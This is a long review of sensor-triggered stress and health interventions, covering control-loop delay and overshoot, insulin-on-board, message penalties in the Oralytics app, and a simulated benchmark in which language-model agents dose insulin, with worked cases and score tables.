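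The study's only two participants were experts in the technology and knew what they were looking for. One asked for help with 16 of 48 events, usually straight away, while the other asked for help with 6 of 50, mostly after waiting until evening. Neupane and colleagues suggest that some problems had faded by evening, which is plausible, but the two participants also had different chatbots and presumably different temperaments. The 98 events leave out any detections they dismissed by answering "No" on the phone, so the share of all alarms that deserved a response may have been lower still. One in five is therefore a poor estimate for anyone else, though the study does show that a detector can correctly identify a change in the body when the person doesn't want help.

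An obvious response is to let the person decide. In *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management*, Dongre, Neupane and colleagues (2026) describe EmBot, a phone app they built that tells the person it has detected stress and lets them confirm this, reject it or explain what is happening before the chatbot begins. Fifteen mental health experts tried the app or watched a walkthrough and then gave interviews. They expected people to tire of the notifications, and some suggested capping the number of alerts, adapting their pace and watching for signs that the person had lost interest. One wanted the chatbot to give its reason, such as a rise in the person's heart rate.

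The researchers simulated the stress events, and nobody used EmBot in daily life, so the interviews provide design ideas but no evidence yet that those ideas work. With the detector in the example, the confirmation step would also require the person to answer 26 questions a day to avoid 18 unwanted conversations. Confirmation makes more sense once a stricter detector has removed most false alarms, and if each rejection makes the next false alarm less likely.

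### Intervene, wait or abstain

Affective Agent, the system that adjusts indoor conditions, tries to filter its alarms without asking anyone. Two of its three options leave the person alone. It can wait if another five minutes may clarify the case, or abstain if the evidence is too poor to justify any action.

The language model receives a summary of the last five minutes of sensor data, with a note on signal quality. Three conventional classifiers also estimate stress, mental load and thermal comfort, and the model treats their estimates as evidence that may be wrong. It first fills in a fixed set of fields: what the signals indicate, whether they are reliable, what happened after similar attempts, whether the person's schedule permits an interruption and what effect to expect. In a second pass, it checks its provisional decision against the results of those earlier attempts, the context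 and the person's known preferences, and may revise it.

In an example from Mun and colleagues, a person's heart rate and skin conductance have risen while they are sitting still. The signal is of moderate quality, and one earlier attempt in similar conditions failed. The person is on a morning break, and warmer lighting might help. The second pass gives no reason to reverse the decision, but it recommends only small, safe adjustments because the system has too little information about this person to personalise its response.

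Two versions of the agent, built on different small language models, matched the simulator's reference answer in 78% and 81% of 1,600 simulated decisions. A controller with fixed rules matched it in 48%. Removing the second-pass check from the first version lowered its accuracy from 78% to about 72%. A measure that weights the three options equally fell further, from 0.62 to 0.46, so the check seems to matter most for the less common decisions.

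The comparison favors the language models because they were trained on examples from the same simulator that supplied the test answers, including worked reasoning for each case. The fixed rules had no such preparation. The simulator also leaves out people who refuse a change because they are in a bad mood. Still, the experiment shows that a very small model can learn a complicated rule for when to hold back.

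The agent's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 26 to 30 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the fixed rules. Mun and colleagues use ordinary software to make the agent abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold, so this safeguard depends on an unreliable number. Each decision took 54 to 83 seconds on a small computer. The break may be over by then, so the researchers recommend checking the situation again immediately before acting and discarding decisions that are out of date.

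### Why a strong correction can overshoot

Suppose the alarm is right and the person does want help. The agent can still do harm by pushing too hard, and the danger grows with the delay. A short equation is enough to see why. Let x be the deviation from the target, k the gain and d the delay in steps:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

At each step, the loop corrects by a fraction k of the deviation from d steps earlier. The delay may come from a slow sensor or from an action that takes time to work, and the result is the same either way.

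With no delay, a gain of 0.8 works very well, shrinking a deviation of 20 to 4 and then to 0.8. Now suppose there is a delay of two steps and the deviation has been 20 for some time.

| Step | Deviation with k = 0.8 | Deviation with k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | −12 | 8 |
| 3 | −28 | 2 |
| 4 | −31.2 | −2.2 |
| 5 | −21.6 | −4.6 |
| 6 | 0.8 | −5.2 |
| 7 | 25.8 | −4.5 |
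| 8 | 43.0 | −3.2 |

With the higher gain, the first correction brings the deviation down to 4, close enough to stop. But the loop bases each correction on the state two steps earlier. The next two readings are therefore still 20, and it subtracts another 16 each time. It starts pushing back up only at step 5, when it first gets a reading below the target. At step 6 the deviation is almost zero again, but the loop is acting on readings of around −30, and it drives the state up to 43. The next low point is −64.

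With a gain of 0.3 the state also passes the target, reaching −5.2, but each swing is smaller than the last and the deviation dies away. The boundary between the two outcomes has an exact formula. The deviation settles if and only if

0 < k < 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)).

Matsunaga (1999) states this condition in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* and credits it to Levin and May's population biology paper, *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976), and to later work by S. A. Kuruklis. The limit on the gain is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step and 0.618 with a delay of two, and it keeps falling as the delay grows. If an agent revises its plan every day but the benefit takes 30 days to show, its gain must stay below about 0.05.

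Settling is a weak requirement, because the state may still swing past the target several times first. In the example, the state approaches the target without passing it only if the gain is at most 4/27, or about 0.15.

### How people differ from the equation

The equation treats the gain, k, as a constant, but k is the product of how hard the loop pushes and how strongly the person responds. If the person's response doubles, a loop that the designer set safely at 0.4 behaves as if the gain were 0.8, and it begins to swing. Marks, van Rheede and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, a tutorial on devices that stimulate nerves, warn that stimulation may do nothing until it is strong enough to activate the nerve, that further increases may have less and less effect, and that this relationship can differ between people and within one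 person over time. A gain chosen at a clinic visit may therefore be wrong by that evening.

In the equation, nothing changes unless the loop acts. But stress often fades by itself, which can damp the swings. If a deviation halved by itself at every step, the limit on the gain with a two-step delay would rise from 0.618 to about 0.78. Either way, the swings would eventually stop growing because bodies and devices have limits, but a person could spend a long time swinging between those limits.

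Overshoot is also harder to correct in many real systems, because their actions work in only one direction. The loop in the table pushes the state back the other way after each overshoot, but an ordinary insulin pump can only stop delivering insulin, not remove what it has already delivered.

### Overlapping insulin doses and adaptive brain stimulation

Insulin delivered under the skin keeps working for hours, so a second dose can easily be given before most of the first has acted. In an invented example, a person's glucose is 200 mg/dL, the target is 110, and each unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 30, so the right correction is 3 units. An hour later, one-third of the insulin has acted and the sensor reads 170. A loop that uses only the sensor reading would reasonably give 2 more units to cover the remaining 60. Together, the five units lower glucose by 150, to 50 mg/dL, well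 below the level of 70 that doctors usually treat as low.

Electrical stimulation looks safer in this respect, because the energy reaches the tissue immediately. Marks and colleagues call drug delivery "sluggish by comparison". They compare adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease to a home thermostat, because it keeps beta power near a set level. Beta power is the strength of the brain rhythm linked to slow movement (about 13 to 30 cycles a second).

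Delay also has less obvious sources. A device has to average a noisy rhythm for a while before it can tell a lasting rise from a brief burst, and a longer average gives a steadier but less current reading. Marks and colleagues note that relief from stimulation may take weeks or months in depression and epilepsy, so a loop that adjusted itself based on symptoms would have to do so very slowly.

Effects can overlap even when only one of them comes from the device. Suppose a person with Parkinson's disease takes levodopa, the standard drug, while their beta power is high. The stimulator responds to the high reading before the drug has begun to work. Once the drug takes effect, the person may get more treatment than they need, which can cause involuntary movements. If the device received the time of each dose, it could wait for the drug to take effect before responding.

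### Remedies and their costs

Lowering the gain is the simplest remedy, and it requires only a rough idea of the delay in the person's response. However, it also makes the correction slower. In the example with a two-step delay, a gain of 0.1 never overshoots, but a quarter of the original deviation remains after ten steps. If each step is five minutes, a stressful meeting may be over before the agent has had much effect. For a slow problem such as poor sleep over several weeks, the slower correction hardly matters.

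A tolerated range around the target limits the damage from a poor score and stops the loop from reacting to random variation in the sensor. Within the range, a brain stimulator holds its dose steady and a coaching agent stays silent. The person therefore has to put up with small deviations that the loop could have corrected. The range also has little effect on large deviations. With a range of 5 either side of the target, the first three values in the unstable example would still be 4, −12 and −28, because the loop is responding to old readings of 20.

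A minimum interval between actions makes the loop wait until the effect of the last one has had time to show. With the same gain of 0.8, no earlier corrections still pending, and an action only every third step, the deviation stays at 20 until the first correction takes effect, drops to 4, stays there for three steps and then drops to 0.8. This removes the swings, but if a new problem starts just after an action, the person has to wait for the loop to act again.

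Minimum intervals between interventions and daily caps are common. *Toward Tailoring Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention Systems for Workplace Stress Reduction* (Suh, Howe and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that 43 employees of a technology company used for four weeks. The system sent at most four prompts a day, and none within two hours of the last prompt or an hour of a completed exercise. Marks and colleagues describe a similar limit in an epilepsy implant that switches stimulation on when it detects a possible seizure. After five stimulations in a row, the implant stops stimulating until the detected event has ended.

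A cap on daily prompts limits how often the agent interrupts the person, but it doesn't improve the agent's choice of when to prompt. If only 31% of alarms are right and the agent acts on four a day regardless of their quality, the person gets about one useful prompt a day and no help in nine of the ten windows when they needed it. An agent limited to a few prompts should save them for when its evidence is strongest, although it may then reach the evening with some unused.

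The most precise remedy is to track how much of the effect of earlier actions is still to come. In the insulin example, the loop would calculate that the person needs 2 more units, subtract the 2 of the original 3 that have yet to act, and give nothing. Insulin pumps make this kind of calculation, and diabetes clinicians call the insulin that has yet to act "insulin on board". In the equation, the same method allows a gain of 0.8 despite the two-step delay. If no corrections are under way at the start, the deviation stays at 20 for two steps and then falls to 4, 0.8 and 0.16.

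This performance depends on an accurate estimate. If the person responds twice as strongly as the loop assumes, the deviation falls from 20 to almost −20, climbs back to 19 and swings for a long time before it settles. A loop that underestimates how long insulin lasts gives extra doses, while one that overestimates it withholds insulin the person needs. For an agent that manages stress, the estimate would be little more than a guess, because breathing exercises have no known equivalent of insulin's absorption curve. Until one is found, a low gain and a long interval between actions are safer.

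### Prompts as doses

The effects of an agent's messages overlap too. A prompt may help within minutes, but the irritation it causes can last, and a person who has seen the same suggestion 20 times may stop reading. The benefit shows up quickly in the data, while the harm shows up later, when the person ignores messages or deletes the app. An agent that judges each prompt by what happens in the next half-hour will therefore send too many.

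The workplace study by Suh and colleagues suggests when prompts are unwelcome. Across 1,585 prompts, employees were less likely to respond when they had more meetings. The odds of a response were 1.77 times as high for prompts that employees had postponed themselves. People who postpone a prompt are presumably keener to begin with, so this doesn't prove that offering a delay helps, but a delay is easy to offer.

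That system's stress score rose with the number of meetings in the day, so it tended to send prompts on the days when people had the least time for them. The threshold for a prompt was based on each person's average in the first week, which was low enough that many ordinary moments would exceed it. The two-hour rule and the daily cap probably did much to keep the number of prompts down.

Prompts can get people to respond more without helping them more. Shimgekar and colleagues cite a four-week workplace study in which sensor-triggered prompts led people to complete more exercises than scheduled prompts did, but did not reduce stress significantly more.

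Habituation, the weakening of a response through repetition, also applies to the content of a prompt. *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (Ben Yehuda, Gilad-Bachrach and Udi, 2024) cites an earlier four-week study in which engagement fell as the system kept recommending the same exercises. A learning algorithm can easily cause this, because it repeats whatever worked best until it stops working. The paper's algorithm keeps a counter for each exercise, which is 3 if the exercise has gone unused for three rounds and −3 if the system has chosen it three times running. The expected benefit of an exercise depends on this counter as well as on the person and the situation, so a favourite exercise drops from first place when it is overused and returns after a rest.

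In a trial with 29 parents of young children, this method did better than random selection on both engagement and stress reduction. The groups were small, and the algorithm also used personality and phone data, so the trial doesn't show that the counters alone produced the advantage. Rotating the exercises also doesn't reduce the number of interruptions. The parents were most receptive when moving between activities, for instance from the afternoon's activities to the bedtime routine, which suggests that an agent could help more by waiting for such a transition than by reacting to a peak in stress.

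### How Oralytics charges for a prompt

Oralytics, a dental-care app, goes further and penalizes its algorithm for sending messages. A toothbrush with sensors records how long and how hard a person brushes, and the algorithm decides twice a day whether to send an encouraging message. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its use with 79 people recruited from dental clinics in Los Angeles, for 70 days each. The algorithm learned one policy from everyone's data and updated it every Sunday.

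With only 140 decisions per person, the designers thought they had too little data to learn how today's message affects next week's brushing. They chose a simpler kind of algorithm, a contextual bandit, which learns the immediate result of each action in each situation. Left to itself, such an algorithm treats annoyance as free. The designers therefore added the later cost by hand, as Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*. The algorithm learns from

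R = Q − C,

where Q is the quality of the brushing session and C is the charge for a message. Q is the number of seconds spent brushing, minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The charge is zero if the algorithm sends nothing. If it sends a message, two conditions can each add to C:

- The person has been brushing well (a recent average above 111) and has received messages at more than about half of recent decision times.
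- The person has received messages at more than about 80% of recent decision times, however well they brush.

Both averages cover the past week and give more weight to the most recent days. The designers included the first condition because they believed people who already brush well will lose patience sooner.

Before the trial, the designers planned a penalty of 100 for each condition a message met. Since Q counts seconds of good brushing, a message that meets one condition has to add more than 100 seconds to be worth sending. A message that meets both has a penalty of 200, which is more than the highest possible score for a session, so no improvement in brushing could offset it. The penalty therefore acts as a soft limit on how often messages are sent, and the limit is tighter for people who need them least.

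The designers tested different penalties in simulation and judged each by the brushing itself (Q) rather than by the adjusted score the algorithm was learning from. This is a sensible precaution, because an algorithm could look successful on the adjusted score merely by avoiding penalties. The version with no penalty did worst in every simulated setting.

That result is limited evidence for the penalty, because the simulated people became less responsive when they crossed the same thresholds that triggered it. The designers had built the simulation from the brushing records of 13 people who had never received a message, so they had to assume how habituation works. The simulation shows only that the penalty helps if that assumption is right. If people tire of messages much sooner than the designers assumed, or hardly at all, the thresholds are in the wrong place.

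A penalty for sending messages also does not correct their timing. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 1,808 half-days from the Oralytics trial in which a participant both received a message and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the person had brushed before the message came. In the rest, the person brushed an average of 2.2 hours after the message. The app scheduled messages by the usual brushing times that participants gave at the start, and it never updated those times. It also could not cancel a message when someone had already brushed, because the toothbrush uploaded its data only when it was put back on its charger, and the system normally received those data only in time for the next day's decisions.

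Gullapalli and colleagues propose that the app learn each person's brushing times and keep updating its estimates. On the trial's data and in simulation, this placed messages shortly before brushing more often than the fixed schedule did. An ongoing randomised trial uses the method, and its preliminary results are similar. It is not yet known whether people brush better, because the evaluations so far have measured only whether messages come at a useful time. Timing still has to come first, because an algorithm that learns from late messages may estimate that messages have no effect and send fewer to people they could have helped.

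## A worked case of language-model agents dosing simulated insulin

Insulin dosing is a hard test for a language-model agent because glucose sensors make errors and each dose keeps working for hours. In *DiabAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put five language models in charge of simulated insulin pumps for three days at a time, with no real people involved.

The project has three components. Agentic Physiological Control is a framework that lets a language model read and operate medical devices. DiabetSim simulates people with type 1 diabetes, who depend on insulin from a pump or injections, along with their devices, meals, exercise and illnesses. SweetBench is a set of 212 tasks that run in the simulator.

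### What the agent sees and does

At each decision, the agent receives the glucose sensor's readings, the state of the pump, a log of its own actions, and estimates of how much insulin and carbohydrate have yet to act. It also keeps notes on how this person has responded to earlier meals, activity and doses. In the main tests, it receives no reports of meals, exercise or illness. Other versions of the tasks give it the time and carbohydrate content of each meal, and some of these also include free-text reports, such as a plan to eat later.

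The agent then takes one action. It can give a single dose, called a bolus, or temporarily change the basal rate, the pump's slow background flow. It can request a fingerstick blood test, recalibrate the sensor, give the person carbohydrate or do nothing. It can also replace the infusion set, the tubing and cannula that carry insulin from the pump into the skin. The simulator can make an infusion set leak, so the pump may record a much larger dose than the body receives.

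Under the framework, with each decision the agent also sets when it will next check and which events, such as an alarm or a reported meal, should trigger an earlier check. In the main tests, however, the agent decided every 60 minutes, and events could trigger at most six extra decisions a day. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well language models choose their own timing.

The simulator records the person's true glucose at every moment but never shows it to the agent. Inferring it is a large part of the agent's task, because a real sensor measures the fluid between cells, lags behind the blood and can drift. Scoring uses the true values, so an agent gains nothing by bringing a faulty sensor's reading into range. This protection against cheating exists only in simulation, since nobody has a complete record of a real person's true glucose.

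### The SweetBench score

Li and colleagues wrote 32 scenarios and adapted each to between four and eight simulated people. In one, a person takes insulin for a meal, cancels the meal and then exercises. Others involve illness, overlapping doses, faulty sensors or leaking pumps. Each task lasts 72 hours and receives a score from 0 to 100:

S = 0.50T + 0.35H + 0.15V

- T is the percentage of time that true glucose spends between about 72 and 144 mg/dL. This range is narrower than the usual clinical one, 70 to 180.
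- H measures the avoidance of low glucose. It is 100 if glucose never drops below 70 mg/dL, and 0 if it spends 15% of the time or more below that level.
- V rewards low variability. It is 100 if the standard deviation is 18 mg/dL or less, and 0 if it is 108 or more.

The main comparison was with OpenAPS, an open-source program that adjusts insulin by fixed rules.

| Controller | Decision interval | Score | T | H | V |
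|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 min | 73.54 | 54.58 | 97.29 | 81.28 |
| OpenAPS | 15 min | 71.19 | 51.62 | 96.45 | 77.48 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 60 min | 70.58 | 49.07 | 97.93 | 78.42 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 60 min | 68.61 | 44.95 | 97.25 | 80.64 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60 min | 67.15 | 43.58 | 96.65 | 76.90 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 60 min | 66.25 | 41.00 | 96.80 | 79.17 |

Opus 5.5 beat OpenAPS by 2.35 points, mostly by keeping glucose in range for about 43 more minutes a day. The other four models scored below OpenAPS. Two simpler rule-based controllers scored 61.16 and 63.57, but they give mealtime insulin only when someone reports a meal, and nobody reported meals in these tests.

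The different decision intervals make the comparison hard to interpret. When Li and colleagues ran OpenAPS once an hour, it scored 63.20, below all five language models. But someone choosing a controller has no reason to run OpenAPS that slowly, because it needs very little computing power and could respond to each new sensor reading, every five minutes. The benchmark results don't include a five-minute interval. Shortening the interval from 30 to 15 minutes added 2.8 points, and a similar gain from shortening it to five would erase Opus 5.5's lead.

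Another disadvantage for OpenAPS is that its dosing program adjusts only insulin, while the agent can also order blood tests and give carbohydrate. The published averages have no confidence intervals. The results are good evidence that the best language model can roughly match an established controller in this simulator, but weak evidence that it is better.

### Case E04, the leak that came back

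Some episodes go very poorly, which the average doesn't show. In case E04, an adolescent girl's infusion set starts leaking shortly after the episode begins, and her sensor sometimes reads too high. Only 15% of the insulin reaches her body, so a bolus of 2.5 units delivers less than 0.4 units.

The agent, running on Opus 5.5, found from blood tests that the sensor was wrong. It also detected that insulin was having little effect, but repeatedly attributed this to unreported food or a change in the girl's insulin needs. It finally replaced the infusion set nearly 13 hours after the leak began, which restored insulin delivery to 100%.

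The leak came back at about 24 and 48 hours with the same symptoms, but the agent, which had already replaced the infusion set once, never replaced it again. At 50 hours, with the sensor at the top of its display range, it gave another 2.5 units. Over three days it requested 60 boluses. The pump delivered 59 and rejected one because it came too soon after the previous one.

The agent's score was 47.37, against 66.20 for OpenAPS. Its three components were 10.65 for time in range, 100 for avoiding lows and 47.00 for variability:

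0.50 × 10.65 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.15 × 47.00 = 5.33 + 35 + 7.05 ≈ 47.4

The agent earned 35 of its 47 points by avoiding low glucose, which is easy when most of the insulin is leaking out. The girl's glucose was in range for less than eight of the 72 hours. Under the same formula, a person whose glucose stayed at exactly 400 mg/dL for three days would get nothing for time in range but full marks for the other two components. Their total of 50 would be higher than the agent's score in E04, although a real person in that condition would need urgent treatment.

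Some other measures handle this better. The glycemic risk index, described in the review *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, counts very high glucose separately from moderately high glucose. A benchmark could also report the worst episodes alongside the average.

Very high glucose is especially dangerous for people with pumps, because they usually take no long-acting insulin. If the pump fails, they can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids called ketones. *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls* warns that ketones can develop within four to six hours of an interruption in insulin delivery. The girl's first leak lasted more than twice that long, though ketones might have built up more slowly because she was still receiving some insulin. The SweetBench score has no term for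 ketones.

*Diabetes and technology* (Khin, Liarakos and colleagues, 2025), a guide for British doctors, describes what pump users learn to do when glucose is unexpectedly high and the pump or infusion set may have failed. They should promptly check glucose and ketones, inject a correction dose and change the set. The injection bypasses the suspect tubing. For *Insulin infusion sets associated with adverse events*, Neves, Martins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 118 pump users in São Paulo and found that serious interruptions could occur without setting off the pump's alarm. They advise changing the set when a bolus fails to bring high glucose down.

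The agent therefore didn't need to be certain that the set was leaking, because changing it after several failed boluses was an easy way to find out. Li and colleagues don't report what the agent wrote in its notes after the first repair, so it may have failed to record the lesson, or recorded it but not used it. They suggest that agents should state their uncertainty explicitly and request measurements that distinguish between possible causes.

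Ordinary software could also help. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* describes a detector that compares glucose readings with insulin delivery. On data from 20 people, it caught 71.8% of infusion-set failures and raised about one false alarm every three or four days. There is little evidence on how well it works when a controller is also adjusting the insulin, but such an alarm would at least have given the agent reason to reconsider the leak as a possible cause.

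### Case F06, the biased sensor

The same model did much better in case F06, in which a 9-year-old girl receives insulin for breakfast but misses the meal and then exercises. Her sensor reads too high, so her glucose appears normal while it is dangerously low.

Ten hours into the episode, the sensor read about 94 mg/dL, but a blood test that the agent requested showed 50. The agent gave 12 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate and tested again. The next morning the sensor read about 91. Citing the earlier error, the agent ordered another blood test, which showed 51. After 15 grams of carbohydrate, the girl's glucose rose to 86 within 15 minutes. On the third morning the agent cut the basal rate to 20% before the expected drop.

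The girl still had some lows, but she spent 3.47% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 11.00% under OpenAPS. That is about two and a half hours instead of eight. The agent scored 72.75 and OpenAPS 48.52.

The fault in F06 was easier to identify than the one in E04 because a blood test gives a second measurement of the same quantity within minutes. In E04, no available instrument measured how much insulin was reaching the body. The agent could test for a leak only by changing the infusion set and then watching glucose for some time, and a large unreported meal could have produced similar readings. An agent that checks its sensor well may therefore be poor at checking whether its actions are taking effect.

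### More information or more decisions

Li and colleagues also tested whether an agent benefits more from extra information or from more frequent decisions. They ran Opus 5.5 on two scenarios, a leaking infusion set and mixed-intensity exercise, with three levels of information and four decision intervals. Each of the 24 combinations had a single 72-hour run. These are the scores at two of the intervals:

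| Information | Leak, every 60 min | Leak, every 15 min | Exercise, every 60 min | Exercise, every 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device readings and the agent's own records | 55.19 | 62.10 | 82.12 | 85.27 |
| Meal times and carbohydrate added | 60.07 | 66.70 | 96.29 | 98.78 |
| Free-text reports also added | 98.38 | 97.80 | 97.86 | 98.84 |

With hourly decisions, the full set of information raised the score by 43.2 points in the leak scenario and 15.7 in the exercise scenario. With only the basic information, deciding every 15 minutes instead of every hour added about 7 points in the leak scenario and about 3 in the exercise scenario. It also used about four times as much input text, which makes the model more expensive to run.

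The most useful information differed between the scenarios. For exercise, the meal reports accounted for about 14 of the 15.7 points. For the leak, they accounted for only 5, and the free text accounted for the other 38. The framework allows people to report device problems, so the free text may have included a report of the leak. If so, the result shows that the agent can act on a correct explanation but doesn't show whether it can find one.

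That would still be useful in practice, because the person wearing the pump can notice things the glucose sensor can't detect. Neves and colleagues list the smell of insulin among the reasons to change an infusion set. After a bolus fails, an agent could ask whether the skin around the cannula is wet or smells of insulin, and the answer might help more than several extra decisions.

With one run per combination, small differences in these scores could easily be due to chance. A gain of 43 points is less likely to be, but it comes from one simulated man with one kind of fault.

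### Learning over a week

A seven-day experiment tested whether the agent's notes help. It used six combinations of person and scenario, each run once under every condition. The model's weights did not change, so the agent could improve only by carrying information forward.

| Carried over to the next day | Score, day 1 | Score, day 7 | Score, whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.6 | 73.9 | 71.1 |
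| Notes | 73.1 | 80.5 | 74.4 |
| Notes and a plan from a daily review | 72.7 | 85.6 | 78.7 |
| Notes, a plan and feedback on earlier plans | 74.3 | 86.3 | 79.0 |

The four versions began within two points of each other and ended the week about 12 points apart. Keeping notes helped, and reviewing them at the end of each day helped more. The review required extra calls to the model, so some of its benefit may have come from more computation. Nearly all the improvement was in time in range. No version let glucose fall below 70 mg/dL, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether memory prevents lows.

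It also doesn't show that the agent's notes were accurate. A simulated person whose body responds much the same way all week is easier to learn about than someone who changes jobs, falls ill or starts a new medicine.

### A fast controller and a slow agent

Frequent decisions help, but language models are slow and expensive, so Li and colleagues tried dividing the work. A rule-based controller built on OpenAPS ran a fast inner loop, adjusting the basal rate whenever a new sensor reading arrived. The language model still ran hourly, as a slower outer loop that supervised the controller and handled boluses, carbohydrate and device problems.

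| Scenario | Agent alone | Fast controller alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping slow meals, woman aged 39 | 80.56 | 71.77 | 85.19 |
| End of a stressful period, boy aged 15 | 80.22 | 79.12 | 82.75 |
| Eating again after illness, boy aged 9 | 74.67 | 67.67 | 74.51 |

The combination beat the fast controller in all three cases. It beat the agent in two and tied it in the third. This is the most promising design in the project, because the person would still have a working controller if the language model were slow or unavailable. Three runs are too few to determine the size of the benefit.

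When the agent sets a temporary basal rate, that rate overrides the fast controller until it expires or the agent cancels it. This is risky because the controller can't reduce the rate if the agent sets it too high. The runs didn't test this danger, since no simulated patient's glucose fell below 70 mg/dL. It would be safer to let the fast controller reduce insulin at any time, whatever the agent has ordered.

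### VentAgent and LLM-T1D

Two other projects have put language models in charge of simulated bodies, with more checks on each decision. *VentAgent* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a team of agents to adjust a ventilator for simulated patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. Every 30 minutes for a simulated day, two agents proposed settings, three reviewed them, and a coordinator chose which to use. The reviewers considered how to protect the lungs, supply oxygen and keep the blood from becoming too acidic. A separate audit agent checked the reasoning at each stage.

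In severe cases, the team broke the limit on blood acidity 7.98% of the time. The same underlying model broke it 28.06% of the time when it reasoned step by step without the team, and 36.57% when it had only worked examples to follow. Removing the reviewer for acidity worsened the ventilation score far more than removing the audit. This supports giving each important outcome its own reviewer, whereas SweetBench adds everything into one number. Hao and colleagues still want human supervision and physical limits, such as pressure valves, that no software can override.

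In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, Sarkar (2026) trained two small language models to imitate an insulin controller that had learned by trial and error in simulation. The system, LLM-T1D, explains each dose in plain language. A fixed safety layer between the model and the pump caps total active insulin and blocks boluses when glucose is already falling quickly towards a low level.

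In simulated adults, the better language model kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 73.5% of the time. (The similarity to Opus 5.5's score of 73.54 is a coincidence, since that score combines three measures and uses a narrower range.) The comparison treatment, in which people announced their meals and sometimes miscounted the carbohydrate, achieved 69.78%. But the language model had a higher rate of catastrophic failure, which Sarkar defines as glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL, at 1.60% compared with 0.35%. In adolescents, the language model did worse on both measures.

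Neither project's checks would clearly have solved E04. VentAgent's audit checks for contradictions between a diagnosis and an action, and LLM-T1D rejects a dose that conflicts with the model's explanation. In E04 the explanation was wrong, but the action agreed with it, because more insulin is a sensible response to unreported food. A cap on active insulin might have stopped some of the boluses, but the infusion set would still have needed replacing.

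### What simulation leaves unknown about people

Li and colleagues acknowledge that DiabetSim differs from real physiology, which limits how far their results apply to patients. Research on other controllers suggests that this difference could matter a great deal. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight kinds of insulin-dosing algorithm to respect safety limits. The algorithms often broke those limits when tested on simulated people who were not in their training data. A filter that predicted the effect of each action and discouraged dangerous ones recovered much of the lost safety. The algorithms were not language models, but they failed when moved from one group of simulated people to another, and real people may differ from both groups.

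Simulated patients also cooperate more readily than real ones. In F06, a child eats carbohydrate when the agent decides she should and has her finger pricked whenever it requests a reading. A real child might be asleep, at school or tired of blood tests, and SweetBench deducts no points for the burden. Real people also take insulin on their own initiative, forget to mention it and describe their symptoms badly. Such omissions can change a model's advice. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Opus 5.5 what to do about a child's high glucose but didn't mention earlier doses. In 34.2% of its answers, the model recommended insulin without adequately warning that earlier insulin might still be active. DiabetSim supplies an estimate of active insulin at every decision, so the agent never faces that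 problem in the same form.

Trials in people have so far done little to fill these gaps. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and found seven, most small and short. The trials reported no increase in severe lows or ketoacidosis, but they tested systems such as dose calculators, advice for hospital doctors and compact neural networks that run pumps. None of the systems the review lists is a language-model agent that controls a pump from hour to hour.

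## Telling the effect of an intervention from natural recovery

In a simulator, researchers can run the same three days twice, once with each controller, and compare the results. But when a real person's stress falls after a breathing exercise, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so an agent can easily conclude that the exercise caused a drop that would have happened anyway.

### Why a high score falls by itself

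Suppose a person's stress score has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and successive readings have a correlation of 0.5. If the readings follow bell curves, the expected next reading is

E[next] = 50 + 0.5 × (current − 50).

After a reading of 70, the expected next reading is 60 even without an intervention. A reading that high usually combines a real rise in stress with a chance factor, such as sensor noise or a run up the stairs. The chance factor rarely repeats, and the real rise tends to fade. Statisticians call this drop regression to the mean.

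When an agent acts at a score of 70, the next reading will be lower about 88% of the time even if the action does nothing. Harmful actions can look successful too. If an exercise added 5 points to the score, the expected next reading would be 65, and the reading would still be lower than 70 about 72% of the time.

A stricter trigger raises fewer false alarms, but it also makes a useless action look more effective. *Triggering just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Bögemann, Krause and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme for young adults whose initial threshold counted the top 40% of a person's baseline readings as stressful. With the scores in the example, an agent using that threshold would see an average fall of about 5 points even if its action did nothing. If it acted on only the top 5%, it would see a fall of about 10.

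The same thing happens over weeks, because people tend to look for help with stress when they are having a bad month. The MOODS Study, which tracked people's daily stressors, reported that stress became less intense and less frequent over 14 weeks. Its 26,521 momentary ratings make the measurement of that trend more precise, but they can't show what caused it.

A comparison group gives some idea of how much a before-and-after figure can mislead. In *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026), stress fell by 0.65 points among people who used GUIDE, a system that generates support with AI, and by 0.35 points in a control group. GUIDE's advantage was 0.30 points, less than half of the fall its users reported. Natural recovery may not explain all of the control group's improvement, since that group also did an exercise in rethinking a stressful situation.

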